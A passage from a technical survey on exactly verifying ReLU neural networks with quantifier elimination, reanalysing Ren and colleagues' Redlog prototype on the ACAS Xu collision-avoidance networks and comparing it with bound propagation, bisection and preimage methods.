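Nearly all of the 113 billion inequalities in the table would be useless. Each would compare y with a constant, and only the tightest lower and upper bounds could matter. Most inequalities in the intermediate lists are unnecessary too. Jing and colleagues cite a result that the shadow of a polyhedron with m faces in n dimensions has at most on the order of m^⌊n/2⌋ faces, where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. For 18 inequalities in five variables (four inputs and y), that suggests hundreds of necessary inequalities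 at any stage. The rest are redundant, which means that they follow from the others and deleting them doesn't change the solutions.

Linear programming, the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints, can find redundant inequalities. One drops an inequality and computes how far a point that satisfies all the others could violate it. If no such point violates it, the inequality was redundant. Leonid Khachiyan pointed out that removing redundant inequalities brings Fourier–Motzkin elimination down to singly exponential time. Jing and colleagues achieve the same with matrix arithmetic alone and prove a time bound of about m^(5n/2), multiplied by smaller factors. Both bounds depend on removing redundant inequalities after each elimination step, because the next step can square their number.

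Avis and Jordan (2024), in *Parallel Redundancy Removal in lrslib with Application to Projections*, report that this cleaning accounts for virtually all the computation in their version of Fourier–Motzkin elimination, so they spread the tests over many processors. If two inequalities are equivalent given the equations, each is redundant as long as the other stays, and two processors working independently could delete both, which would make a computed range too wide. Avis and Jordan avoid this by first using the equations to remove variables, after which equivalent inequalities become identical and easy to spot. They also cite Hans Raj Tiwary's proof that projecting a polyhedron given by inequalities is NP-hard, so a version that is fast on every input is unlikely to exist.

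Wu and colleagues improve the bounds differently, by using which variables occur together. Removing a variable creates new inequalities only among the variables that shared a constraint with it. If the pattern of shared constraints resembles a tree, a good elimination order keeps these groups small. Treewidth measures this resemblance and is low for patterns close to a tree. Wu and colleagues prove that for constant treewidth the worst case drops from doubly to singly exponential. Fully connected networks lack this structure. From the second hidden layer on, the equation for an ACAS Xu neuron's weighted sum contains 51 variables, the sum itself and the 50 activations of the previous layer, so the encoding has treewidth at least 50. The result may be more useful for networks in which each neuron has only a few connections.

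When y is the only free variable, most of this work is unnecessary. For one activation case, minimising and maximising y with two linear programs gives the interval directly. Elimination is worth the extra work when several variables stay free or when the answer has to be a formula.

### Cylindrical algebraic decomposition

For formulas with products of variables, the standard method is cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), which George Collins introduced in 1975. It divides the space of all variables into finitely many cells so that each polynomial in the formula keeps the same sign (positive, negative or zero) throughout a cell. The formula is then either true or false on the whole cell, and testing one sample point determines which. To find the cells, the algorithm first removes variables one at a time until one remains, each time replacing the polynomials with others whose zeros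 mark where the cell boundaries meet or turn back. It then adds the variables back one at a time, building cells of higher dimension. In the worst case, the running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables, including the free ones. Linear formulas don't need CAD, because solving a linear constraint for a variable always gives a linear expression, and substituting it keeps the formula linear. Solving a polynomial constraint can give expressions with roots, or solutions that can't be written using roots at all.

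### Solvers

Ren and colleagues used Redlog, a computer-algebra package by Andreas Dolzmann and Thomas Sturm. It implements virtual substitution and partial CAD, a variant of CAD that needs less computation because it leaves some cells unbuilt. Redlog works best when the quantified variables occur with low degree, and in a ReLU network the degree is always 1. Wu and colleagues ran their CAD experiments in Mathematica, a commercial system for symbolic mathematics that also eliminates quantifiers. Z3, an open-source solver from Microsoft Research, is mainly for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which means deciding whether a formula with arithmetic has a solution, but it also includes procedures for quantifier elimination.

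Virtual substitution is the natural first choice for a range formula because the formula is linear, has an "or" for each branching neuron, and has quantifiers that are all of the same kind. *Adapting Real Quantifier Elimination Methods for Conflict Set Computation* (2015) rates virtual substitution as significantly better than CAD, in theory and in practice, and links the theoretical advantage to formulas that do not alternate between "there exists" and "for all". Fourier–Motzkin elimination is still a good option within a single activation case if only one or two variables remain after using the equations to eliminate the others.

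The weak point of virtual substitution is the number of test terms. *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* classes it among the eager methods, which try every term, and says that the set of terms may grow quickly, although the worst growth it describes concerns integers. A lazier procedure uses an SMT solver to find one solution of the formula, eliminates the variables only for the case where the same neurons are active, and adds a constraint that excludes the outputs already found. It repeats these steps until no solution remains. On the example network, this procedure would never examine the impossible case. If it began with x = −1/4, where only h₂ is active, it would obtain the whole range [−1/2, 0] in the first round and need just one more query to confirm that no outputs lie outside it.

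Ren and colleagues found that Redlog could compute the exact range of a single neuron in at most a few tens of seconds when six to eight branching neurons remained in the layers before it. One more branching neuron could push the time above 1,000 seconds or cause a timeout. They attribute this to the number of disjunctions, but another branching neuron only doubles the number of activation cases, which would turn 30 seconds into 60. The rest of the increase probably comes from the growth of intermediate formulas inside the solver. A solver that handled the cases separately, or lazily, might therefore get somewhat further, though the number of cases would still double with each branching neuron. With a limit of about eight, Redlog could not handle the full encoding of an ACAS Xu network unless nearly all the neurons turned out to be linear over the chosen box.

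## Simplifying the network layer by layer, and the results on ACAS Xu

Over a small box, most neurons in an ACAS Xu network are linear. Ren and colleagues therefore work through the network from the first hidden layer to the last, removing every neuron that is linear over the box. When they reach the outputs, the range formula may be small enough to solve.

### The procedure

1. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, write a range formula in which the weighted sum z is the free variable. Eliminating the inputs gives the neuron's exact z-range.
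2. Read the neuron's state from its z-range. If it is always active, replace its activation with z, which is a linear expression. If it is always inactive, replace the activation with 0. If it is branching, keep both cases of the ReLU.
3. For each neuron in the next layer, write a range formula that contains the box and everything that is left of the earlier layers. Eliminate all variables except z, and simplify as before.
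4. Continue to the output layer. The outputs of an ACAS Xu network have no activation function, so their z-ranges are the output ranges.

Neurons in the same layer do not depend on each other, so the prototype computes their ranges in parallel threads. With one thread per neuron, a layer would take only as long as its slowest neuron. The prototype has to process the layers in order, because each formula depends on the simplifications made in earlier layers.

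The example network from the encoding has two hidden neurons, both branching, so there is nothing to remove. A larger version shows the procedure at work. Let x again run from −1 to 1, and let the first hidden layer be

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x + 1/2), h₃ = ReLU(x + 2), h₄ = ReLU(x − 3).

The second hidden layer and the output are

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ + 3/4), g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + 5h₄ − 4), y = 2g₁ + g₂.

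| Neuron | Weighted sum after earlier replacements | Exact z-range | State | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x | [−1, 1] | branching | none |
| h₂ | x + 1/2 | [−1/2, 3/2] | branching | none |
| h₃ | x + 2 | [1, 3] | always active | x + 2 |
| h₄ | x − 3 | [−4, −2] | always inactive | 0 |
| g₁ | h₁ − h₂ + 3/4 | [1/4, 3/4] | always active | h₁ − h₂ + 3/4 |
| g₂ | x − 2 | [−3, −1] | always inactive | 0 |

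The first layer needs little quantifier elimination. Each input occurs only once in a weighted sum, so the sum is smallest when each input is at the end of its interval that makes its term smallest. The range for g₁ is harder to find because h₁ and h₂ both depend on x. The earlier elimination showed that h₁ − h₂ runs from −1/2 to 0, and adding 3/4 gives the interval in the table.

After the replacements, y = 2h₁ − 2h₂ + 3/2. The range formula now has two disjunctions instead of six, so there are 4 activation cases instead of 64, and the exact range is [1/2, 3/2]. None of the replacements changes the output for any input in the box, so solving the full formula would give the same range. The simplification has to be repeated for a different box.

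In an ACAS Xu network the saving can be much larger. If eight neurons are branching, substitution removes the activations of the other 292 and all the weighted sums. Besides y, the formula for an output then contains 13 variables (the five inputs and eight activations) instead of 605.

### Why the earlier layers stay in the formula

Computing each layer's ranges from only the previous layer's ranges would be simpler, but it can give ranges that are too wide. In the example, h₁ lies in [0, 1] and h₂ in [0, 3/2]. These intervals alone allow the weighted sum of g₁ to be anything from −3/4 to 7/4, although its exact range is [1/4, 3/4]. The sum would reach −3/4 only if h₁ were 0 and h₂ were 3/2. No input gives both values, because h₁ = 0 requires x ≤ 0 and h₂ = 3/2 requires x = 1.

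The wider interval also makes g₁ appear to branch. A procedure that passed on only ranges would put g₁ in [0, 7/4] and y in [0, 7/2], an interval three and a half times as wide as the exact one. In a deeper network, the next layer would start from intervals that are too wide, and the errors would build up.

Ren and colleagues avoid this by including the whole simplified upstream network in every formula. The branching neurons of all earlier layers therefore count towards Redlog's limit of about eight, so ten branching neurons could be too many for the output formula even if no layer contained more than two. The outputs are usually the hardest part, because every branching neuron is upstream of them.

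### Finding linear neurons with cheaper bounds

*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) shows that deciding whether a neuron branches is NP-hard. Adding one more ReLU after any network's output creates a neuron that is always active exactly when the output never drops below 0, so a fast way to find that neuron's state would also be a fast way to verify the original network. The Honeywell procedure may have to solve 300 such problems before it reaches an output.

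Pruning, however, requires only the sign of z, not its exact range. If the exact range is [1, 3], a quick over-approximation of [0.2, 5] is enough to show that the neuron is always active. Zhong and colleagues use this in a tool called REDNet, which simplifies a network before another tool verifies it. They find the linear neurons by running CROWN, a bound propagation method, on graphics processors. The reduced network has exactly the same outputs as the original over the chosen inputs. In their experiments, it had on average 10.6 times fewer ReLU neurons, and 95 times fewer in the best case. The complete verifier α,β-CROWN ran about 1.5 times faster on average when REDNet simplified the networks first.

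Substitution is enough to remove an always-active neuron from the range formula, because a formula has no layers. REDNet needs an extra step, because deleting the neuron from a network connects the layer before it directly to the layer after it, and many verifiers require each layer to connect only to the next. Zhong and colleagues therefore merge a layer's always-active neurons into a smaller group. They add a constant to keep the new neurons' sums above 0 and subtract it in the following layer.

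Quick bounds will miss some linear neurons. The final range is still correct if the formula keeps both cases for every neuron whose state is uncertain. But the missed neurons add unnecessary disjunctions, and with a limit of about eight, two or three extra could decide whether Redlog finishes. The best approach is probably to compute quick bounds for all neurons first and use quantifier elimination only where those bounds lie on both sides of 0. Ren and colleagues suggest in general terms that their method could be combined with other verification tools, but they do not report an experiment of this kind.

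### Two ways to deal with too many branching neurons

If too many neurons still branch after pruning, one can replace some of them with their ranges. A single constraint, such as 0 ≤ h₁ ≤ 1, then replaces the neuron's two cases and the constraints that connect it to earlier layers. The result is still sound because the true value always lies in that interval, but the neuron is now independent of the inputs and of every other neuron, so the output range becomes an over-approximation. The wider ranges can also make later neurons appear to branch when they do not, which undoes part of the simplification.

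Ren and colleagues recommend replacing only branching neurons, and possibly only some of those, since keeping the linear ones adds little computation. They give no rule for choosing which to replace, though the choice can greatly affect precision. In the example, replacing h₁ with [0, 1] while keeping h₂ exact is no more precise than replacing both. The weighted sum of g₁ still runs from −3/4 to 7/4, because h₁ and h₂ can only offset each other if both remain functions of x.

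The other option is to split the input box. The exact range over the whole box is the union of the exact ranges over its parts, and each part usually has fewer branching neurons. Suppose we cut the example at x = 0. To the left of the cut, h₁ is always inactive and only h₂ branches, and the output range is [1/2, 3/2]. To the right, h₁ and h₂ are both active, and the output is always 1/2. The exact range over the whole box is therefore [1/2, 3/2]. On the left, we could even replace h₂ with its range and still get the exact output range, because h₁ is constant there.

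This cut works so well because h₁ switches at x = 0. A cut at x = 1/2 would leave two branching neurons in the left part. Ren and colleagues mention cutting evenly or along boundaries where neurons switch, but do not specify which inputs to split.

Splitting doesn't reduce precision, but it can take more time. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs produces 2⁵ = 32 boxes, and halving them again produces 1,024. If the boxes are processed one after another, the first round of splitting saves time only if the average time per box falls by more than a factor of 32. This is quite possible when the number of branching neurons is near Redlog's limit.

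### Robustness tests at five points

Ren and colleagues wrote their prototype in Python and tested it on N₁,₁, the ACAS Xu network for encounters in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and no time remains before the aircraft lose vertical separation. They used 10 threads on a machine with 40 logical cores and stopped any computation after 7,200 seconds. They took the five reference points from the *Reluplex* experiments.

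The tests used δ = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025. These values apply to the scaled ACAS Xu inputs, where each quantity has been divided by roughly the width of its full range. At δ = 0.005, the distance can change by about 300 feet in either direction, each angle by 1.8 degrees and each speed by about 6 feet per second. Ren and colleagues consider even these changes large for a study of adversarial robustness.

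For each box, the prototype computed the ranges of all five scores. The lowest score determines the advisory, so every point in the box gets the same advisory if the entire range of one score lies below the ranges of the other four. Each cell in the table gives the verdict, then the time with over-approximated ranges and the time with exact ones.

| Point | δ = 0.005 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
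| P1 | settled; 23 s / timeout | unknown; 24 s / timeout | unknown; 542 s / timeout |
| P2 | settled; 26 s / 112 s | settled; 31 s / timeout | unknown; 85 s / timeout |
| P3 | settled; 16 s / 21 s | settled; 35 s / 75 s | settled; 49 s / timeout |
| P4 | settled; 20 s / 35 s | settled; 65 s / timeout | unknown; 287 s / timeout |
| P5 | settled; 22 s / 75 s | settled; 40 s / timeout | unknown; 143 s / timeout |

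The exact computation finished for four of the five points at δ = 0.005, one at 0.01 and none at 0.025. Over-approximated ranges settled the label for five, four and one points at the same three values of δ. In all five tests where the exact computation finished, the over-approximation settled the label faster, so the exact ranges added nothing to deciding labels. They are more useful for measuring how far a score can move, which the prototype also did for P3.

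Exact computation becomes much harder as the box grows. Doubling δ multiplies the volume of a five-dimensional box by 32 and allows more neurons to switch. P1 timed out even at δ = 0.005. P5 took 75 seconds at that size, but 16,216 seconds, about four and a half hours, at δ = 0.01, where Ren and colleagues let the computation run past the time limit. Halving every side of the larger box would give 32 boxes of the smaller size. If each also took 75 seconds, the total would be 2,400 seconds, about a seventh of the time without splitting. This estimate may be too optimistic, since the 32 boxes have different centres from the one that took 75 seconds, and some could contain more branching neurons. Ren and colleagues thought splitting could help here, but had not yet tried it.

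A point with an "unknown" verdict may still be robust. Katz and colleagues had proved all five points robust at both 0.01 and 0.025. They do not name the network they used, but if it was N₁,₁, then the prototype failed to confirm a true property in all five "unknown" cases. The over-approximated ranges may have overlapped only because they were too wide, or the exact ranges may overlap as well, even though "clear of conflict" has the lowest score at every input. It is unclear which explanation is right, because the exact computation timed out in all five cases. Ren and colleagues propose splitting the box or adding constraints to the formula on which score is lowest, and the second remedy would help under either explanation.

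It is also hard to connect the timeouts to the limit of six to eight branching neurons, because the results do not include how many each test had. P3 took only 21 seconds at the δ where P1 timed out, so the position of the box matters as well as its size.

Quantifier elimination computed exact output ranges for a network with 300 hidden neurons, in under two minutes, for neighbourhoods of four of the five points tested. This shows that the method can work on a network of this size, but five points are too few to show how often it would succeed. Even if the points had been drawn at random, four successes out of five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%, at the 95% confidence level. Katz and colleagues call their choice of points arbitrary. Every label that the prototype settled was "clear of conflict", so the tests provide little evidence about regions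 where the network advises a turn.

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) later tested N₁,₁ on a more varied sample of 25 reference inputs, five for each advisory. Its tool computes bounds on the probability of each advisory when two of the five inputs vary, and it took 21 seconds on average over 125 problems. This time is not usefully comparable with the Honeywell prototype's, since the tool computes something different and only two inputs vary. But the same 25 points would be a better test of exact range computation than the original five points.

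### A property over a larger box

Ren and colleagues also tested φ₁, the property that limits the "clear of conflict" score to 1500 for a distant, slow intruder. Katz and colleagues define its input box by the minimum distance, a drone speed of at least 1,145 feet per second, and an intruder speed of at most 60 feet per second. Both angles can take any value.

The prototype split the range of each of the five inputs in half and computed the range of the score over each of the 32 resulting sub-boxes. The union of the results was [−522.12, 1453.19], so φ₁ holds for N₁,₁. Each sub-box took 82 seconds on average.

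The interval is enough to prove the property, but 1453.19 is probably not the exact maximum. Ren and colleagues ran this test mainly to evaluate over-approximation combined with splitting, and they do not claim that the union is exact. The sub-boxes are also large. Each one spans 180 degrees in both angles, compared with 18 degrees for the robustness tests at δ = 0.025. Its volume in scaled inputs is about 20 times as large, using the upper limits of 60,760 feet and 1,200 feet per second that Katz and colleagues give elsewhere for distance and drone speed. Exact computation timed out at all five points with the smaller boxes, so an average of 82 seconds for exact ranges over the larger ones would be surprising, even if the network is closer to linear when the intruder is far away.

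If the ranges are over-approximations, the test gives an upper bound on the score but not its actual maximum. The bound is only about 47 below 1500. On another network, the same 32 sub-boxes might give an upper bound above 1500 even if the property held, and the prototype would have to split them further.

### The estimate for all 45 networks

From this one test, Ren and colleagues estimate that their prototype could check φ₁ on all 45 networks in 2,624 seconds. They compare this with over 443,560 seconds for Reluplex and 14,603 for ReluVal, a tool that combines bound propagation with splitting. They say the estimate assumes similar performance on the other networks and enough hardware to process all sub-boxes in parallel.

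The figure is hard to reconcile with that description. It equals 32 × 82, the time to run a single network's sub-boxes one after another. The next table shows how long 45 networks would take under different arrangements if each of the 1,440 sub-boxes needed 82 seconds and 10 threads.

| Arrangement | Threads | Time |
|---|---|---|
| all sub-boxes one after another | 10 | 118,080 s |
| four sub-boxes at a time | 40 | 29,520 s |
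| one network at a time, its 32 sub-boxes in parallel | 320 | 3,690 s |
| 45 networks in parallel, the sub-boxes of each in sequence | 450 | 2,624 s |
| all sub-boxes in parallel | 14,400 | 82 s |

The estimate therefore requires running all 45 networks at once, which takes 450 threads. If all sub-boxes ran in parallel, as in the stated condition, the calculation would finish much sooner, when the slowest sub-box finished. On the machine that Ren and colleagues used, the best case is the second row, and even that assumes that four computations do not slow each other down.

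The times for the other two tools come from *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), which introduced ReluVal. They are measured totals over the 45 networks, so comparing them with a hypothetical run on 450 threads is unfair. ReluVal ran on a server with 16 processor cores. Run sequentially, the prototype would take about 33 hours, roughly eight times as long as ReluVal and about a quarter of the time for Reluplex. With all 40 logical cores used perfectly, it would still take twice as long as ReluVal. The advantage over Reluplex looks more secure, particularly because the Reluplex total includes runs stopped by a timeout and is therefore only a lower limit, but the hardware differs here too.

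All these calculations also assume that N₁,₁ is typical, but φ₁ is much harder to prove for some networks than for others. Katz and colleagues proved it for 41 networks in about 9,600 seconds each on average, and the remaining four timed out. A few hard networks could also account for most of the total time with quantifier elimination, especially if they needed a second round of splitting into 1,024 sub-boxes.

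More fundamentally, the test probably did not compute exact ranges. If so, its speed shows how fast the prototype runs when it over-approximates and splits, much as ReluVal does. The robustness tests are better evidence of how much computation exact ranges require, and in those tests the computation already failed for most points at δ = 0.01.

Running the prototype on the other 44 networks would answer many of these questions, but no one appears to have published a replication or a larger test. The 2021 ReLIC paper by Ren and colleagues adds no measurements. In 2019 they had planned thorough tests against Reluplex and ReluVal, better algorithms for over-approximation and splitting, and a solver adapted to this kind of formula.

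## Reading robustness from exact ranges

Exact ranges directly answer one of the two robustness questions, since the two ends of an output's range show how far that output can move. Whether the label can change depends on which score determines the label at each input, and separate ranges do not contain that information.

### Overlapping ranges

The Honeywell prototype certifies a label if the range of its score lies entirely below those of the other labels. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) tests whether the range lies entirely above the others, for classifiers that choose the label with the highest score.

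Exact ranges can overlap even when the label never changes. Suppose the example network, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1/2), has a second output y′ = y + 1/10, and the higher output decides the label. For x between −1 and 1, the exact range of y is [−1/2, 0] and that of y′ is [−2/5, 1/10]. These ranges overlap between −2/5 and 0, so the test is inconclusive. Yet y′ is 1/10 greater than y at every input, so the label never changes.

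Splitting the box eventually helps. Between x = −1/2 and x = 0, y falls as fast as x rises, so the two ranges separate only on pieces shorter than 1/10. Repeated halving first gets below that length at 1/16, so this interval needs eight pieces. Two more cover the rest of the box, where y is constant. Splitting therefore takes ten pairs of ranges to establish what a single subtraction shows, and with five inputs the number of pieces could be far larger.

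Exact ranges can sometimes prove that the label does change within the box. Suppose label A wins at the reference input, but A's exact minimum over the box is lower than B's. A then loses to B at the input where A reaches its minimum, because B's score there is at least B's own minimum. A also loses somewhere in the box if its exact maximum is lower than B's. For ACAS Xu, where the lowest score wins, both comparisons are reversed. Over-approximated ranges cannot support this argument because the network may never reach their endpoints.

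### Differences and joint outputs

The remedy is to subtract first and compute the range afterwards. For the example network, the formula is

∃x ∃h₁ ∃h₂ ∃y ∃y′ (Box(x) ∧ Net(x, h₁, h₂, y, y′) ∧ d = y′ − y),

and eliminating everything except d leaves d = 1/10. With more than two labels, one computes a range for the winning score minus each rival score. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) calls these differences margins and defines a network as locally robust exactly when the smallest margin over the neighbourhood is positive. In practice, one can add a final layer that does the subtraction, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) does, and leave the rest of the network as it is.

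This should take little extra computation. The formula for a single score already contains every branching neuron, and subtracting another score changes only the last linear equation. An ACAS Xu network has five scores but only four differences from the winning one. Subtraction also makes over-approximation less harmful, because the effects of neurons that influence both scores partly cancel. In the example they cancel completely, so d would still be exactly 1/10 if intervals replaced both h₁ and h₂. With ranges of differences, Ren and colleagues might have settled some of their "unknown" cases in about the same time.

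One can also leave all the outputs free and compute the joint output set. In the example, this is the line segment from (−1/2, −2/5) to (0, 1/10). The label could change only where y′ ≤ y, and no point on the segment satisfies this. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) applies this approach to the ACAS Xu networks, using a geometric method instead of quantifier elimination. It computes all the exact output sets and then intersects them with the unsafe region. On φ₁, the property with the large input box, it was no faster than ReluVal, because the box contains many linear pieces and the method computes the output set of every piece before checking any of them. A joint output set is therefore most useful when an engineer has several questions about the same box, since the differences are enough to check a single label.

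### How far an output can move

Ren and colleagues calculated an exact output change for point P3 on the network N₁,₁ with δ = 0.01. The "clear of conflict" score at P3 is −0.02157623, and its exact range is [−0.02158274, −0.02157095], so the score can fall by 0.00000651 or rise by 0.00000528. The smallest ε for which this output meets the (δ, ε) definition is the larger change, 0.00000651, or about 0.03% of the score. The definition covers every output, so a full verdict would require calculating ε for the other four scores as well and taking the largest of the five values.

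If the score were linear on this box, it could rise from its value at P3 exactly as far as it could fall, because P3 is at the centre and opposite moves from there change a linear function by equal and opposite amounts. The two deviations differ by 0.00000123, which is more than a hundred units in the last decimal place that Ren and colleagues kept. That is too large to be rounding error, so at least one neuron must be branching.

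### How far the inputs may move

An engineer may instead start with a tolerable output change ε and want the largest safe δ. The formula then has δ as its free variable. If y₀ is the output at the reference input x₀, it is

∀x ∀z ∀a ∀y ((−δ ≤ x − x₀ ≤ δ ∧ Net(x, z, a, y)) ⇒ −ε ≤ y − y₀ ≤ ε).

Ren and colleagues describe their version in words, as a modified range formula with δ as a variable and the other variables "properly quantified". The inputs need "for all" because the output must stay within ε for every input in the neighbourhood. With "there exists", the formula would be true for every δ, since x₀ itself always qualifies. The formula is still linear because δ appears only as a limit on x − x₀.

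A solver can look for the unsafe values of δ and then negate the result. For the example network at x₀ = 0, the output is −1/2. With ε = 1/5, the activation cases give:

- **Both neurons active (x ≥ 0).** The output stays at −1/2, so no violation occurs.
- **Only h₂ active (−1/2 ≤ x ≤ 0).** The output is −x − 1/2, which differs from −1/2 by −x. A violation requires x < −1/5, and the neighbourhood contains such an x exactly when δ > 1/5.
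- **Neither active (x ≤ −1/2).** The output is 0, which is too far from −1/2. The neighbourhood reaches these inputs when δ ≥ 1/2.

The fourth case is impossible, as before. Joining the results gives δ > 1/5, so the safe values are δ ≤ 1/5.

If ε also stays free, the answer is

δ ≤ ε ∨ ε ≥ 1/2,

which covers every tolerance at once. Up to ε = 1/2 the inputs may move exactly as far as the output may, and beyond that any δ is safe because the output never moves by more than 1/2. A range cannot provide this, because it belongs to one fixed box.

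For P3, Ren and colleagues set ε = 0.000003 and obtained δ ≤ 0.00460093247 in 4.5 seconds. In physical units, this bound allows the distance to the intruder to change by about 280 feet and each angle by about 1.7 degrees. The 4.5 seconds exclude the forward pass that must run first, which took 75 seconds in the robustness tests.

Proportional scaling gives nearly the same limit without quantifier elimination. If the deviation grew in proportion to δ, the limit would be 0.01 × 0.000003 / 0.00000651, or about 0.00461. The computed limit is only 0.16% lower, and rounding in the published figures could account for nearly all of that difference. The score evidently falls almost linearly as the inputs move away from P3, and the non-linearity visible in the range mainly affects how far the score can rise. This case therefore hardly tests the method on strong non-linearity, where proportional scaling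 can be dangerously wrong. For the example network at x₀ = 0, δ = 1 gives a deviation of 1/2, so scaling this down to ε = 1/5 would give a safe limit of δ = 2/5, which is twice the true limit.

### Why the answer depends on the forward pass

The δ formula, like the range formula, is too large for Redlog until the network has been simplified. The prototype therefore first simplifies the network with the layer-by-layer procedure, using an initial value δ₀ (0.01 for P3). The simplified network agrees with the original only within δ₀ of the reference input, because further away a neuron that the procedure treated as linear may switch.

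Suppose we simplify the example network around x₀ = 1/4 with δ₀ = 1/8. Both neurons are active throughout this neighbourhood, so the simplified network is y = −1/2. Its output is constant, so every δ keeps it within 1/5 of its reference value. But the original network's output starts to change once x drops below 0. It has moved by 1/5 at x = −1/5, so the true limit is δ ≤ 9/20.

Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing an ε below ε₀, the exact deviation from the forward pass. Some input within δ₀ moves the output by ε₀, which is more than ε, so the limit must be smaller than δ₀. This reasoning fails if the forward pass used over-approximated ranges, because the network may never produce a deviation of ε₀. One then has to compare the computed limit with δ₀. If the limit is larger, it is not valid, but the network is still robust up to δ₀, provided the simplified network kept both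 cases for each neuron that might branch. Finding the exact limit would require another forward pass with a larger δ₀, which would probably involve more branching neurons.

### Bisection and exact radii

The usual way to find the largest safe δ is bisection with a yes/no verifier. This works because a network that is robust at one δ is also robust at every smaller δ. As Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) describe in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, the search starts with one radius known to be safe and another known to be unsafe, and tests a radius between them. If the verifier proves robustness, the tested radius becomes the new lower bound. If it finds a counterexample, the counterexample's distance from the reference input becomes the new upper bound, which may be smaller than the tested radius. After a timeout, both bounds stay the same and the procedure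 tries another radius.

Bisection would need about 30 queries, starting with the interval from 0 to 0.01, to match all eleven decimal places of the P3 result. That much precision is rarely useful. Ten queries would determine δ to within 0.00001, which is less than a foot of distance to the intruder. The prototype took about 80 seconds, including the 75-second forward pass, so ten queries would take the same time if each took eight seconds. Ren and colleagues point out that Reluplex and ReluVal rely on bisection, but they report no timing comparison for this task. The exact method has a clearer advantage when ε is also free, because bisection would have to start again for every tolerance.

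Bisection can be slow on larger networks. When Elsaleh and colleagues ran it with the verifier Marabou on a classifier of handwritten digits, using 1,000 images and a precision of 0.001, it finished within the time limit for only 160. They then let Marabou reuse results from earlier queries. If a combination of active and inactive neurons cannot produce a violation in a large neighbourhood, it cannot produce one in a smaller one, so the verifier can skip it. This raised the number of solved images to 185 and cut the average time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds.

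An optimiser can also compute the radius without bisection. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) uses mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity when some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables are 0 or 1, depending on whether each neuron is active. For every rival label, the program finds the smallest input change that makes the rival's score at least equal to the correct label's score. The smallest of these changes is the exact radius. The encoding comes from a 2017 paper by Vincent Tjeng and Russ Tedrake. In 2019, Ren and colleagues believed they were the first to map δ and ε to each other exactly with branching neurons present. Even if they were, other exact methods could probably have done the same at the time.

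Troxell and colleagues used the exact radii to test five verifiers, including Marabou and α,β-CROWN. When they set δ to 0.999 times the exact radius, several verifiers reported non-existent violations, mainly because of numerical tolerances. Each verifier correctly solved 19 to 27 of the 31 problems built from exact radii, with timeouts counted as failures. These errors matter for bisection because its last queries are closest to the radius. A false violation makes the reported radius too small, which is a conservative error. The opposite error occurred when δ was above the exact radius, where a bug made one popular verifier certify networks that were not robust. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

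### Inputs that lead to a given output

The largest safe δ describes a box centred on x₀, but the inputs that keep the output within ε may extend much further in some directions. The set of all inputs that produce acceptable outputs is called the preimage of those outputs. Quantifier elimination can compute it if x stays free and only the hidden variables and the output have quantifiers. In the example with x₀ = 0 and ε = 1/5, the acceptable outputs lie between −7/10 and −3/10. Their preimage among the allowed inputs is −1/5 ≤ x ≤ 1, which covers 60% of the allowed range. The largest safe neighbourhood, from −1/5 to 1/5, covers 20%.

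For a ReLU network, the exact preimage is a union of polytopes. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) computes it one activation case at a time. Within a case, the output is a linear function of the inputs, so each limit on the output becomes a limit on the inputs, which the method adds to the limits that define the case. Because the inputs remain free variables, the method does not need Fourier–Motzkin elimination. The main difficulty is the number of cases. *When to Trust AI* (2023) gives an example with two neurons per layer, where working backwards produces 4 polytopes at one layer and 16 at the layer before it.

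Computing the exact preimage is #P-hard (*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, 2026), which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP, whereas an ordinary verifier needs to find only one. Recent work therefore mostly approximates the preimage. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) relaxes the problem so that the answer only has to cover a chosen share of the preimage, with a chosen probability.

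*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, a tool that can compute a region inside the preimage, so that every input in the region has an acceptable output. It starts with linear bounds on the network and improves them by splitting on branching neurons, because splitting on inputs works poorly for images. It uses random samples to estimate what share of the preimage the region covers. Björklund and colleagues applied it to convolutional networks for images in which a sticker or a patch of sunlight may hide part of a traffic sign. Such networks are far beyond what Redlog could handle.

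A more radical option is to design the network so that its preimages are easy to describe. *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (2026) proposes a model that has an explicit representation of the preimage by construction. This does not help with a network already trained in the ordinary way.

### Limits of a local result

If δ exceeds the safe limit at all, at least one input violates the requirement, but the limit does not show how common such inputs are. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) criticises formal methods for treating all violations equally. In the example with x₀ = 0 and ε = 1/5, δ = 1/4 breaks the requirement only for inputs between −1/4 and −1/5, a tenth of the neighbourhood. A preimage would show this fraction.

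The results for P3 also do not carry over to other points. Covering the whole scaled input space of an ACAS Xu network with boxes of the same size would take about 50 boxes along each of the five inputs, or 312.5 million boxes. At 75 seconds each, processing them one after another would take over 700 years. This estimate is optimistic, because P3 was the only point where the exact computation finished in time for a box of this size.

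Local robustness does not show that the label is correct. Ren and colleagues note that many classifiers have no complete ground truth to compare with. For images, people usually rely on human judgement, which is imperfect. ACAS Xu is easier to check because the original lookup table records the intended advice. If the network agrees with the table at x₀ and is δ-locally robust there, it gives every input in the neighbourhood the table's advice for x₀. That advice could still be wrong for some of those inputs if the correct advice changes within the neighbourhood.

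## Networks and properties that are not linear

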